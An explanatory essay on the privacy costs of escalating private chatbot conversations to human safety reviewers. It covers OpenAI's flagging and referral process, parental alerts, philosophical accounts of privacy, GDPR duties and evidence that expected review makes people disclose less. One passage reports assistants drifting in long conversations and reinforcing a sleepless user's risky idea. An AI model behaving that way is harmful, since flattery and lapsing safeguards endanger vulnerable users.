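# Costs of escalating private user conversations to human reviewers

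## What it means to send a private conversation to a human reviewer

Escalation means that an automated system passes a user's conversation to a person, who reads it and decides what should happen next. This human reviewer is an employee or contractor of the company that runs the AI assistant. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has described its process in a series of posts since August 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI set their own rules for their assistants, so OpenAI's process is one example rather than an industry standard.

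Hanna, an invented user, is thirty-four. At one in the morning she tells an assistant things that nobody else knows. Thoughts of suicide sometimes pass through her mind, though she has no plan and doesn't expect to act on them. Her partner checks her phone and decides whom she may see. Three weeks ago she stopped taking a medicine without telling her doctor.

The assistant responds first, before any person has read the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT to acknowledge such feelings and steer the person toward help, which means the 988 crisis line in the United States and the Samaritans in Britain.

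### From a flag to a decision

Separate software examines the same words. In *Our commitment to community safety*, posted on April 28, 2026, OpenAI says it uses classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "threat" and "no threat"), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material. These tools flag conversations that may need review. OpenAI notes that a message that looks harmless by itself can be part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. What Hanna wrote last week could therefore affect how the software treats what she writes tonight.

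A trained reviewer then assesses the flagged conversation and sees much more than the line that triggered the software. OpenAI has its reviewers look at the content of the interaction, the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns of behavior over time. It sensibly explains that automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance." But reading this context also exposes more of the user's private life. A reviewer who opens Hanna's chat because of one sentence about suicide will also read about her partner and her medicine. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information, allows that access only through secure systems and binds reviewers to confidentiality.

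The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find that the user broke the rules, or send the case on for more detailed human review. OpenAI calls that last step "escalation". The broader meaning, which includes the first handover from software to a person, is better for weighing costs, because a stranger has already read the conversation by the time anyone decides whether to review it further.

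Only a limited subset of cases goes further. Investigators assess the overall risk in these cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones. If OpenAI decides that an offense warrants a ban, it aims to cut off the user's access immediately, which can include disabling their other accounts and blocking new ones. The user can appeal. If the conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

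On the facts so far, a reviewer would probably dismiss Hanna's conversation, if it reached one at all. She hasn't threatened anyone or asked for anything the rules forbid.

### When the user is a teenager

Her case would go differently if she were fifteen and had linked her account to a parent's. OpenAI launched parental alerts on September 29, 2025, and its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how they work. When software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. If they see acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and push notification, unless the parent has opted out. This is a referral because the company tells someone outside it about a user, even though no police officer is involved.

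The parent learns little about what the teenager wrote. According to OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents receive an alert that activity may indicate a serious self-harm concern, with links to support resources, but they cannot read the conversations. The teenager must agree to link the accounts. Either side can unlink them, and the parent is notified if the teenager does. Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked, and they stop when OpenAI identifies the account holder as eighteen or older.

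OpenAI later extended the alerts to cases where it bans a linked teenager for violent activity, according to a July 13, 2026 update to the launch post that also appears in the Finnish edition, *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta* (2025). The company meant to exclude fiction, gaming, political discussion and general anger, where a reader most needs context to tell talk from intent.

At launch, OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, and argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. But when testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, no alert arrived. Chakarian (2026) reported the result in the *Los Angeles Times* article *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed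 to alert parents*. A missing alert doesn't show which step failed. The software may never have flagged the chats, or a reviewer may have read them and seen no acute distress, and those two failures need different remedies.

### Self-harm and harm to others

OpenAI's rules depend heavily on whom the user might hurt. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that it routed the conversations of users who were planning to harm others to a small team that could ban accounts, and that it might tell the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. But it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement," out of respect for privacy. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported the same policy.

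That commitment covered the police and left open whether employees would read conversations about self-harm. In *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, a German press report on the post, heise online inferred that OpenAI must at least be aware of such conversations if it had a policy of not reporting them. heise also asked the company whether it scanned every chat, including those of paying subscribers who had refused to let it train on their data, but had received no answer by publication. The monitoring was fairly new. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts that, at an earlier stage, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

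For adults, the distinction between self-harm and harm to others mostly still holds, but it is less explicit. The April 2026 post gives harm to others as the ground for notifying the police. For self-harm, it describes only support, which includes crisis lines, encouragement to contact a professional or a loved one, and directions to emergency help in the most serious cases. OpenAI did not repeat its earlier statement that it keeps self-harm cases from the police. An adult reading both posts could reasonably expect that practice to continue, but would be inferring it from what the April post leaves out.

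For teenagers, this distinction became less clear within five weeks. When OpenAI launched parental alerts, it wrote that it was working out when to contact "law enforcement or other emergency services," for example where it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. An overview from the following month, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), lists both parents and emergency responders as people who might receive information about a teenager. Reviewers now also read some adults' self-harm conversations, at least those of adults who have signed up to have a trusted contact alerted, an option described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

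Real conversations also don't fit neatly into the two categories. Suppose Hanna, after describing how her partner treats her, types that some nights she could kill him. She may only mean that she is exhausted, but the remark moves her from the category where OpenAI has spoken of privacy to the one where it speaks of police. A reviewer can't dismiss the remark just because she named no weapon or date, since OpenAI keeps its referral criteria flexible so that a case can qualify without an explicit target, means and timing. Whether she is referred then depends on how one reviewer interprets that sentence.

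*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from a company post of October 30, that OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. The company did not break these down by country or type of threat, or say how many arrests resulted or how many conversations the referrals came from. Police referrals are therefore regular, but their accuracy is unknown. OpenAI has promised a safety report for early 2027 but has not committed to including the missing figures.

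Rijo describes a case in which OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Brazilian authorities held the farmer for 54 days on an accusation that he had discussed plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators had less context than a reviewer at OpenAI would have had.

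### Other ways a person may come to read a chat

People often confuse safety escalation with three other kinds of human access, but users have much more control over some of these than others.

A company may have staff read and rate samples of conversations to improve a model. Users can usually opt out of this with a setting. ChatGPT's is called "Improve the model for everyone," and OpenAI turns it off by default for teenagers with linked accounts. Neither OpenAI's August 2025 post nor its April 2026 post describes a comparable setting for safety review. Hanna might turn off the training setting and conclude that nobody will ever read her chats, but the setting doesn't guarantee that.

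Governments can also demand data through legal process. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, along with 620 for non-content data (such as account details) and 28 emergency requests. Content requests averaged about 73 a quarter, and in the following quarter OpenAI made more than 200 referrals on its own initiative. The comparison is loose because one request may cover several accounts, but it suggests that user data reaches the state more often through referrals than through government requests for content.

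Users can also ask for a review themselves. Someone OpenAI has banned, for example, can appeal, and the company reviews the decision. That person wants the case looked at again and knows it will be, whereas Hanna hasn't asked for a review.

### Why anyone wants a person involved

One reason to involve a human reviewer is that an assistant can misjudge what is good for the user. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent. OpenAI also described a user who hasn't slept for two nights and is delighted to think he can drive around the clock. The assistant could reinforce this idea by exploring it with curiosity. OpenAI has since worked on both problems. The user in the second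 example is happy with the conversation and says nothing that would count as a complaint, so someone outside it has to notice that it is going badly.

A mistake by the assistant in Hanna's chat could be just as hard to notice. It might sympathize with her decision to stop the medicine and never ask whether the suicidal thoughts began afterward. A trained reader might see that the two could be connected.

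A human reviewer can also bring in help from outside the chat, which matters most when the user has told only the assistant. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about the death of Sophie Rottenberg, who at 29 confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Her mother knew only about her anxiety and poor sleep, and later heard the word depression. Nobody can know whether a reviewer would have changed the outcome, but a bereaved family would understandably want someone to have had the chance. Threats to other people create the same demand. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, OpenAI promised in a letter to a Canadian minister to periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software detects potential violence.

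A reviewer would have to do different things to fulfill these two hopes, a check on the machine's judgment and help from outside. In the steps OpenAI has published, the reviewer never talks to the user. The reviewer reads and decides, and any help has to come through a parent, a chosen contact or the police. If an adult has named no contact and threatened no one, it is not obvious what a reviewer could do for her beyond confirming that the assistant had already pointed her to a crisis line.

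Hanna loses some privacy as soon as a stranger opens the chat, whatever the stranger decides. If she expects someone to read her chats, she may say less next time (a chilling effect). The label "suicidal" can bring stigma, lowering her standing in other people's eyes or her own. The system may flag someone who is not at risk, and an intervention may follow anyway. A real emergency may sit in a queue until the decision comes too late to help. The human check may also add very little, either because the reviewer relies too heavily on the software's suggestion (automation bias) or approves it without forming an independent judgment (rubber-stamping).

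## What a user loses when a stranger reads the conversation

Software scans Hanna's chat whether or not a reviewer ever opens it. She may lose some privacy when the software scans it, or only when a person starts to read it. Which is true depends on what privacy is, which philosophers have argued about since the early 1970s, and it affects what a company owes her. If only human reading intrudes, the company can scan everything and concentrate on limiting the number of readers. If scanning also intrudes, the company owes her an explanation, and perhaps a choice, before anyone reads the chat.

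### Three accounts of privacy

On the control account, privacy is the power to decide who learns what about you. The philosopher Julie Inness, who defends this view, describes privacy as control over the line between the public and private parts of one's life. Hanna loses privacy in this sense when somebody else gets to decide what happens to her words, even if that person never reads them.

On the access account, people lose privacy only when someone actually takes in their information. Macnish (2018) defends this view in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* with the example of a diary. Its owner leaves it in a coffee shop and comes back half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. Macnish argues that if the stranger didn't open it, the owner lost control of the diary for thirty minutes but lost no privacy. The owner can still be harmed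 without losing privacy. In another version, the stranger hasn't read the diary but pretends that she has and demands £100,000 for her silence. Macnish thinks this leaves the owner worse off than if the stranger had read the diary out of curiosity and done nothing more.

Helen Nissenbaum named her account of privacy "contextual integrity" in a 2004 law review article. It starts from the setting in which someone shared the information. Each setting has norms about who may pass on what, to whom and on what terms, and a flow of information respects privacy when it fits those norms. A doctor can tell a pharmacist which medicine a patient takes, but telling the patient's employer is a breach. Nissenbaum allows new flows that break with custom if they serve the setting's purposes better than the old ones did.

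The three accounts give different answers about Hanna:

| What happens | Control | Access | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software scans the chat and flags nothing | She loses privacy if she can't refuse the scan | No loss, but a higher risk of one | Depends on whether scanning fits the norms for confiding in a chatbot |
| A reviewer reads the chat unasked and dismisses the flag | Loss | Loss | A breach if the setting resembles a diary, less clearly so if it resembles therapy |
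| Hanna asks for a person to read the chat | No loss, because she chose it | A loss that she wants | No breach if the reader uses it only to help her |

The last row matters for design. Macnish accepts that showing a friend a private letter means losing some privacy, but says the intimacy gained can be worth more than the privacy lost. Hanna could make the same trade with a reviewer, but only if someone offers it to her.

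Contextual integrity is the hardest of the three to apply, because chatbots are too new to have settled norms and people borrow them from elsewhere. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. They left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. Participants tended to treat the chatbot's human-like empathy as a sign of human-like accountability, and wrongly believed that the rules protecting what they tell a licensed therapist, such as the US health privacy law HIPAA, also covered their chats. A sample of 21 people from one online recruitment platform can't establish how common the mistake is. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*,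 quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the same lack of legal protection. Altman said that a lawsuit could force the company to produce users' most sensitive chats, which he called "very screwed up."

A false belief about the law doesn't create a norm by itself. If therapy is the right comparison, it doesn't rule out escalation, since therapists also break confidence when a patient is in serious danger. They may also discuss a case with a supervisor, though patients normally hear about that at the start. Hanna would be surprised to find a second person she has never met and can't talk to reading the session to decide whether it is an emergency.

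### The argument that only human reading intrudes

Richard Posner, then a judge on a US federal appeals court, gave a well-known defense of machine scanning in December 2005, during a public row over electronic surveillance inside the United States by the National Security Agency. "Machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy," wrote Posner (2005), in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, a *Washington Post* article. Applied to chats, and with its unstated premise filled in, the argument runs:

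1. Information about a person invades her privacy only when a being that can understand it takes it in.
2. A computer is not such a being.
3. So a computer that scans a conversation invades nobody's privacy.
4. Scanning picks out the few conversations that matter, which keeps people from reading the rest.
5. So scanning protects privacy on balance, and any intrusion begins when a person opens a flagged conversation.

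The argument's unstated premise is the access account, and anyone who accepts that account should take the argument seriously. A good filter spares nearly everyone whose chats staff might otherwise open at random. OpenAI seems to draw the line in about the same place. In a post about the *New York Times*' demand for user data, it described plans to encrypt messages so that even the company couldn't read them, to detect safety problems automatically, and to let only serious misuse and critical risks reach a small, vetted team.

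Posner's premise about computers is out of date, though. He was thinking of programs that searched for names, addresses and phone numbers, whereas a language model can describe Hanna's relationship in a paragraph. Whether or not that counts as understanding, a program that put "suicidal thoughts, controlling partner" on a reviewer's screen would have passed on the private part of her chat.

Another objection is that conversations are scanned so that someone can read them. Schneier (2014), in *Surveillance by Algorithm*, recalls a Google executive who defended automated reading of Gmail by comparing the computer to a dog that sees its owner naked. Schneier replies that a dog can't remember the details or tell anyone, whereas a computer can store what it receives and alert a person. The computer's owner may also have to hand the data over. He thinks it makes no difference whether anyone looks,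 since "the very fact that they even could is what makes it surveillance."

This objection applies more strongly to safety scanning than to the advertising it was partly aimed at. Google could match advertisements to emails without any employee reading them, whereas a safety flag is useful mainly because it leads a person to read the conversation. Scanning Hanna's chat for signs of self-harm is therefore the first part of a search that a person may finish by reading it.

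Schneier's conclusion still goes too far. If the possibility of reading were the whole injury, a reviewer who opened Hanna's chat would do her no further harm, and she would surely disagree. Scanning seems better described as putting her at risk of an intrusion, which happens when someone reads the chat. Macnish reaches a similar view by starting from access. Someone who has lost control of information and can't tell whether anyone has looked at it is wise to act as if someone has, like a prisoner who can't see whether the guard is watching. The user's relationship with the assistant has then changed before any reviewer gets involved, although whether people actually say less is a separate question.

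Macnish also borrows the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's way of sorting risks by who bears them, who benefits and who decides. While a diary stays in its owner's bag, she fills all three roles. Once Hanna's words are on a company's servers, she bears the risk and the company decides. If a review helps her, she also benefits, and the arrangement resembles a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets. If the review mainly protects the company from lawsuits and bad headlines, the company both decides and benefits while she bears the risk, a combination Macnish regards as often the most troubling. A single escalation can both help Hanna and protect the company. A company that benefits from the reviews it orders has some reason to read more than Hanna would choose, though having to pay reviewers gives it a reason to read less.

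Posner had taken a stricter view of human reading a year earlier. In *Northwestern Memorial Hospital v. Ashcroft* (2004), he wrote the decision that stopped the US Justice Department from obtaining the records of about 45 abortion patients, even with identifying details removed. He reasoned that the patients' privacy would suffer even if nobody could ever identify them. He compared the case to strangers abroad downloading nude pictures of a woman whose name they don't know.

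The law professor Daniel Solove found the two positions hard to reconcile in a reply written the same day as the newspaper article and now on the TeachPrivacy blog. They are compatible on machine reading, because government lawyers, not computers, were going to read the hospital's records. They conflict on human reading, which Posner treated as a harm in itself in 2004. In 2005 he wrote that the only valid ground for forbidding officials to inspect data the computers had picked out was fear of blackmail or political intimidation. The 2004 view fits escalation much better, because Hanna would mind a reviewer reading her conversation even though hardly any reviewer would blackmail her.

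In the 2004 decision, Posner weighed the patients' privacy against what the government could learn from their records. The government lost largely because its lawyer, pressed repeatedly, couldn't say what that was. A company could apply the same test before a reviewer opens a chat by asking what the reviewer could learn from it. In a case like Hanna's, the company might struggle to answer.

### A user who never finds out

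Suppose a reviewer reads Hanna's chat the next morning and decides that she is in no immediate danger. Hanna never finds out, and nothing in her life changes.

On the access account, Hanna has plainly lost privacy. Macnish also has a version of the diary story for this case, in which the stranger reads the diary, hands it back and lies about having read it, and the invasion of privacy is the only harm. On the control account, she lost privacy earlier, when the company gained the power to read her conversation, although some philosophers have revised that account so that a merely possible reading doesn't count. Under contextual integrity, what Hanna knows makes no difference, because what matters is whether the information flowed by the norms of the setting.

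It is harder to say how much this loss matters. A skeptic can fairly ask why a harm that nobody feels should count for much against a possible death. Posner's example of the photographs doesn't settle this, because he appeals to how the woman would feel, and she can feel that only if she finds out. If a discreet professional reads a conversation and the user never learns of it, the harm is probably small, and a fair chance of preventing a suicide would outweigh it.

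Because Hanna doesn't know that someone read her conversation, she can't explain a bitter joke the reader misunderstood or appeal the reader's judgment. Secrecy also can't spare users in general the worry of being read, because companies that review chats have to admit that they do. Once OpenAI had said so, people who confide in ChatGPT were like the diary's owner seeing the closed book on someone else's table, because they couldn't be sure whether anyone had read what they wrote.

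### Health, other people and identity

Reviewers of public posts see what someone chose to publish, but Hanna's chat contains things she has told nobody, several of them about her health. Kwesi and colleagues use the term "intangible vulnerability" for the way people undervalue emotional and psychological disclosures compared with financial or location data. This works against the user, who can't replace an exposed history of suicidal thoughts the way a bank replaces a stolen card number.

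The chat is also about Hanna's partner, who hasn't agreed to the review. He may be as controlling as he sounds, or she may be describing the worst month of an otherwise decent relationship, and the reviewer has only her side. The chat also mentions her doctor and perhaps a friend's breakdown. Even if Hanna consented to the review, her consent wouldn't cover any of these people.

It would be absurd to forbid people to confide about others, since hardly anyone can describe a bad relationship without describing the other person. Friends and therapists often hear these descriptions, on the understanding that they will use them to help the speaker. Under contextual integrity, a reviewer is different because part of the job is to judge whether somebody is dangerous, and a referral could give the police the partner's name along with an accusation he has never heard. The control account gives him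 weaker grounds for objecting to the review, because he lost control of the story when Hanna first typed it. On the access account, he loses more privacy with each new reader.

Length makes all this worse, since months of conversation may include things that Hanna has forgotten she wrote.

A long history also makes Hanna easier to recognize without her name. In the hospital case, Posner expected patients to fear that acquaintances, or people skilled with a search engine, would identify them from their medical and sexual histories. He cited an Illinois court that had doubted whether removing names and numbers would keep patients anonymous. Without names, Hanna's chat would still describe a woman of thirty-four who stopped a particular medicine three weeks ago and whose partner goes through her phone. A stranger could do little with that, but her sister would recognize her at once, as would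 a colleague who had heard half the story, and they may be the people she least wants to find out. A given reviewer is very unlikely to know her, but the chance that someone who does will read the chat grows with the number of readers and copies.

Conversations escalated for safety can't be fully anonymous, because a company that may have to ban an account, alert a parent or call the police must be able to trace the conversation to the user. The Justice Department similarly reserved the right in 2004 to ask for the patients' names later. Its lawyer gave up that right in court, but Posner doubted that anything would stop the government from changing its mind.

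### Siri, Project Lily and what redaction leaves behind

Technology companies have surprised users with human reviewers before. In July 2019 the *Guardian* reported that contractors who graded recordings from Siri, Apple's voice assistant, regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. Apple replied that it graded less than one percent of daily activations and didn't link the recordings to users' Apple IDs. It suspended the grading within days and apologized in August. Apple resumed the program that autumn only for users who had opted in, and only its own employees listened.

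In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, published by the news site 404 Media on September 14, 2026, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for Project Lily to read real users' ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and critique the replies. Cox had seen some of the prompts, as well as leaked internal documents that showed contractors teaching the model to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

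Project Lily's contractors rate answers to improve models, not to decide whether a user is at risk. The project therefore can't show how many people work in OpenAI's safety review or how carefully they handle what they read. It is relevant because it involves the same kind of conversations and gives some idea of what users expect and how well redaction works.

The evidence on whether users expect human review is suggestive but thin. Cox asked someone who works with the prompts whether users know that people read them, and the worker said no. That is one worker's guess about more than 900 million users, but it fits the interviews by Kwesi and colleagues and the reaction to OpenAI's August 2025 post on safety review. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that the post left people "incensed," though angry people are not a random sample of users. Two users have filed a proposed class action, according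 to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy while outside companies reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent.

The contractors who review ChatGPT conversations see no usernames, and OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before they read anything. It acknowledged, however, that sensitive details can still get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that contractors can see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where in the world they may live. This summary could undo much of the protection from removing usernames.

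OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter for the removal. In a 2025 brochure, OpenAI said the model outperformed industry leaders in benchmark tests. The company released it publicly on April 22, 2026, and Data Privacy and Security Insider lists names, addresses, account numbers and private dates among the things it can detect. Constantin reports that OpenAI's page for the model warns that it can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and mask too little when it has limited context. Even a filter that found every name and account number in Hanna's chat could leave her story untouched, because the things she wanted to keep private, a controlling partner and an abandoned prescription, aren't identifiers.

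Apple's remedy doesn't work for safety review, because a system limited to volunteers would miss many of the people it is meant to find. A company can improve a product with volunteers, and Anthropic, according to Constantin, uses human review only for users who switch the setting on. If users can't refuse review, telling them clearly about it becomes more important. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer, and it pointed to a help page only after the story came out. Google puts a line about human review in Gemini itself.

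### What European data protection law requires

American users have little general legal protection. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of six US chatbot developers' privacy policies, describes a patchwork of state laws and a lack of federal regulation. Most general-purpose chatbots also fall outside HIPAA.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), health data are in a special category, along with data about a person's sex life and a few other subjects. A company may not process such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Processing includes storing and automated scanning, so European law applies even before a human starts reading, which is when Posner thinks the invasion of privacy begins.

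The exceptions don't fit safety review well. One is explicit consent, but consent has to be freely given, and OpenAI's posts describe no setting that would let Hanna refuse. Another covers vital interests, but only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. That might fit a user who has stopped responding in an emergency, but Hanna is awake and typing. A company can also rely on a substantial public interest if EU or national law provides for it. Britain, which kept the regulation after leaving the EU, has such a provision for protecting children and adults at risk. Where the law has no such provision, it isn't obvious which exception would cover routine human reading of adults' conversations about self-harm.

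The duty to inform is more straightforward. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in June 2026, lists prompts and uploaded files among the personal data the company collects. When a company collects personal data, the GDPR requires it to tell people what it will use the data for and who will receive it, at least by category. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's own employees don't count as recipients when they act on its instructions. An outside firm normally does. OpenAI should therefore tell Hanna that safety review is one of the purposes and, if contractors from another company receive chats, that they may receive hers. She has no general right to know which employee read them.

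Removing names from conversations doesn't remove a company's duty to inform users. Constantin connects Project Lily to *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment about an EU banking agency that had passed people's comments to an outside firm with codes in place of their names. The court held that the duty to inform applies before any transfer and depends on what the collecting organization knows, whether or not the recipient could identify anyone. OpenAI therefore couldn't excuse a missing notice on the grounds that its contractors see no usernames. Constantin treats the matter as settled, which is a little strong. The case arose under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, with closely matching wording, and the court didn't consider whether any chatbot company's notices are adequate. A regulator would still have to decide whether a help page gives users enough notice.

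Hanna's partner also has rights under the GDPR. A company that gets personal data about someone from another source must normally inform that person, with exceptions where this would take disproportionate effort or defeat the purpose of the processing. A company would have good reason to use those exceptions here, because notifying him would reveal that Hanna had been talking about him.

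## Whether the prospect of human review makes people say less

European law appears to require a company to tell Hanna plainly that staff may read her chats, which gives her a reason to tell the assistant less. A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful or helpful speech because they expect someone to watch or report them. It could harm Hanna even if no reviewer ever opened her chats. It could also defeat the purpose of escalation, because software can flag only what she types.

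### How a warning turns into silence

The prospect of human review changes what Hanna does only if she sees the notice that a person may read the conversation and fears what would follow, perhaps a police officer at the door or a hospital stay she doesn't want. She might then soften her words and write that she has been "a bit low," switch to a service that she thinks nobody monitors, or keep it to herself.

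In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), participants described how a Reddit user would respond to an AI estimate of the privacy risk in a post. Some had the character reword the risky parts, which the researchers called moderate self-censorship. Deleting the post later, never posting it or leaving Reddit altogether counted as extreme. When someone is asking an assistant for help, rewording can do more damage than that ranking suggests, because the assistant will respond to the milder message. The company can count the users who leave, but it can't see what a user left out of a message.

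From outside, ordinary discretion looks much like holding back because of human review. Hanna may leave out her surname and her partner's employer, as she would on any website, and the assistant can help her just as well without them. If she leaves out the medicine because a reviewer might read about it, the assistant can't connect it with her suicidal thoughts. An omission matters here if she would have included the detail had no person been able to read it, and if including it would have helped her. Someone who stops typing threats for fear of the police is also holding back, but few people, except perhaps reviewers looking for threats, would count that as a loss.

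The cleanest test would be to tell a random half of users that reviewers may read their chats, then compare what the two halves type. The research most directly about chatbots relies instead on users' own accounts of what they do or would do.

### What chatbot users report

In the 2025 interview study by Kwesi and colleagues, 10 of the 21 participants said they withheld, disguised or otherwise protected personal details. Most of the ten removed identifying details but still described their feelings. One left out real names and exact dates. Another asked the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book, then discussed her own life through the character. These reports of past behavior are stronger evidence than predictions of what people would do, but nobody checked them against the chats.

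Most of this is ordinary discretion, and participants said it made them more comfortable sharing their feelings. But it can also make users harder for a reviewer to understand, even as they keep confiding. A reviewer who read the story of the woman in the book would have to guess whether she was real. The interviews are less informative about safety review itself, because participants mainly feared that employers, insurers or hackers would get their chats.

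The same group's larger follow-up survey, *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026), covered 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Participants imagined a new chatbot with a particular privacy control and rated how it would change their willingness to confide and their sense of protection. Each person rated four of nine controls, which the researchers had drawn from an audit of 87 chatbots. The options to delete a conversation or a whole account were rated highest for willingness to confide. A setting to opt out of model training was rated lowest for protection, with the odds of a higher rating about a quarter of those for deleting a conversation.

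The opt-out seems to have alerted many participants to a use of their data that they hadn't considered, and some doubted that switching it off would work. A notice about human review could backfire in the same way, especially if users couldn't refuse the review, but the nine controls did not include human review. The comparison with a delete button can't show that mentioning training made people less willing to confide than saying nothing would have. Participants were also saying what they would do with an imaginary chatbot, and they were probably calmer than Hanna was at one in the morning.

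About one in six participants no longer believed that any control could protect them. One came close to describing the chilling effect, writing that too much honesty about one's struggles "could lead to the police showing up at your house." Others worried about people close to them, such as a "snoopy spouse," and one noted that survivors of domestic violence may need to delete a conversation before a partner searches the device. Hanna's partner checks her phone, so she may fear him more than any reviewer. A delete button she trusted might help her speak openly more than a promise about what company staff can read.

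Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, studied people closer to those whom escalation is meant to help. They used an analysis of Reddit posts to design a survey of 202 American adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used a chatbot for emotional support. Just over half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Asked why they turned to AI rather than a person, 62.4 percent said they didn't want to burden or worry anyone, 53 percent worried about judgment or misunderstanding, and 21.3 percent were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One feared being hospitalized because there was nobody else to look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's.

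Lack of care doesn't explain most of this, since 71.3 percent were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) found similar motives among people who had used AI in a mental health crisis: 33 percent feared that other people would judge them, and 26 percent didn't want to burden another human. Many of these users chose a chatbot partly to avoid a human listener, and escalation would let a human see what they said. This is a good reason to expect a chilling effect, but it is still an inference, because people's motives for choosing a chatbot don't show that they would stop using it if a human might review their conversations.

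Varadarajan and colleagues also had participants rank six possible replies to a user who discloses suicidal thoughts. An immediate connection to a human was the first choice of 21.8 percent and the last choice of 24.8 percent. The researchers scored how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handoff over replies that continued the conversation. The average score was +1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among people who had them, and +0.07 among people with two or more markers of risk.

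A score near zero means that the people at highest risk were roughly indifferent rather than opposed. The score also combines crisis-line numbers with human contact, and the contact offered was a live connection, whereas a reviewer reads without the user knowing. The preferences were also about a hypothetical message. Still, a company that asks users in general whether it should bring in a person will probably find more support than it would among the users it most wants to reach.

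### What people hide from doctors, therapists and the army

Research on human professionals offers firmer numbers, some from real behavior. In the best-controlled experiment, *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Carol Ford and colleagues randomly assigned 562 students at three California high schools to hear one of three recordings of a doctor's visit. The doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. Among students who heard either promise, 46.5 percent were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, substance use or mental health, compared with 39 percent of those who heard none.

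The exceptions mattered as well. Of those promised complete confidentiality, 72 percent would have gone back to that doctor, compared with 62 percent of those promised confidentiality with exceptions and 53 percent of those whose doctor never raised the subject. The gap between 62 and 53 percent could be chance, since each group had fewer than 200 people, but it is the most relevant one for a chatbot company. The company can't honestly promise complete confidentiality, so it has to choose between explaining the limits and not mentioning them, and explaining them may have made people more willing to return.

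After hearing a tape, the students only reported what they would do. *A Matter of Trust*, which surveys later research on minors, reports that fear that a doctor will tell their parents makes adolescents more reluctant to seek care and can lead them to forgo it. It also reports that even brief conversations about confidentiality appear to make them more willing to raise sensitive topics.

Soldiers filling in real forms showed a larger gap. US troops complete a health questionnaire around the time they return from deployment, and their answers go on their medical record. Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* describes a 2011 study in which Christopher Warner and colleagues also gave members of one brigade an anonymous form with the same mental health questions. Of 2,500 soldiers invited, 1,712 took part. Suicidal thoughts appeared on 1.2 percent of the named forms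 and 4.7 percent of the anonymous ones. For depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the figures were 4.2 and 12.1 percent.

If the volunteers resembled the rest of the brigade, the named form missed about three-quarters of the soldiers with suicidal thoughts. But the volunteers may have been different, since soldiers with something to report could have been more willing to take part. Soldiers also have unusual reasons to stay silent. They worried about their careers, and many believed that a bad result would delay their return home.

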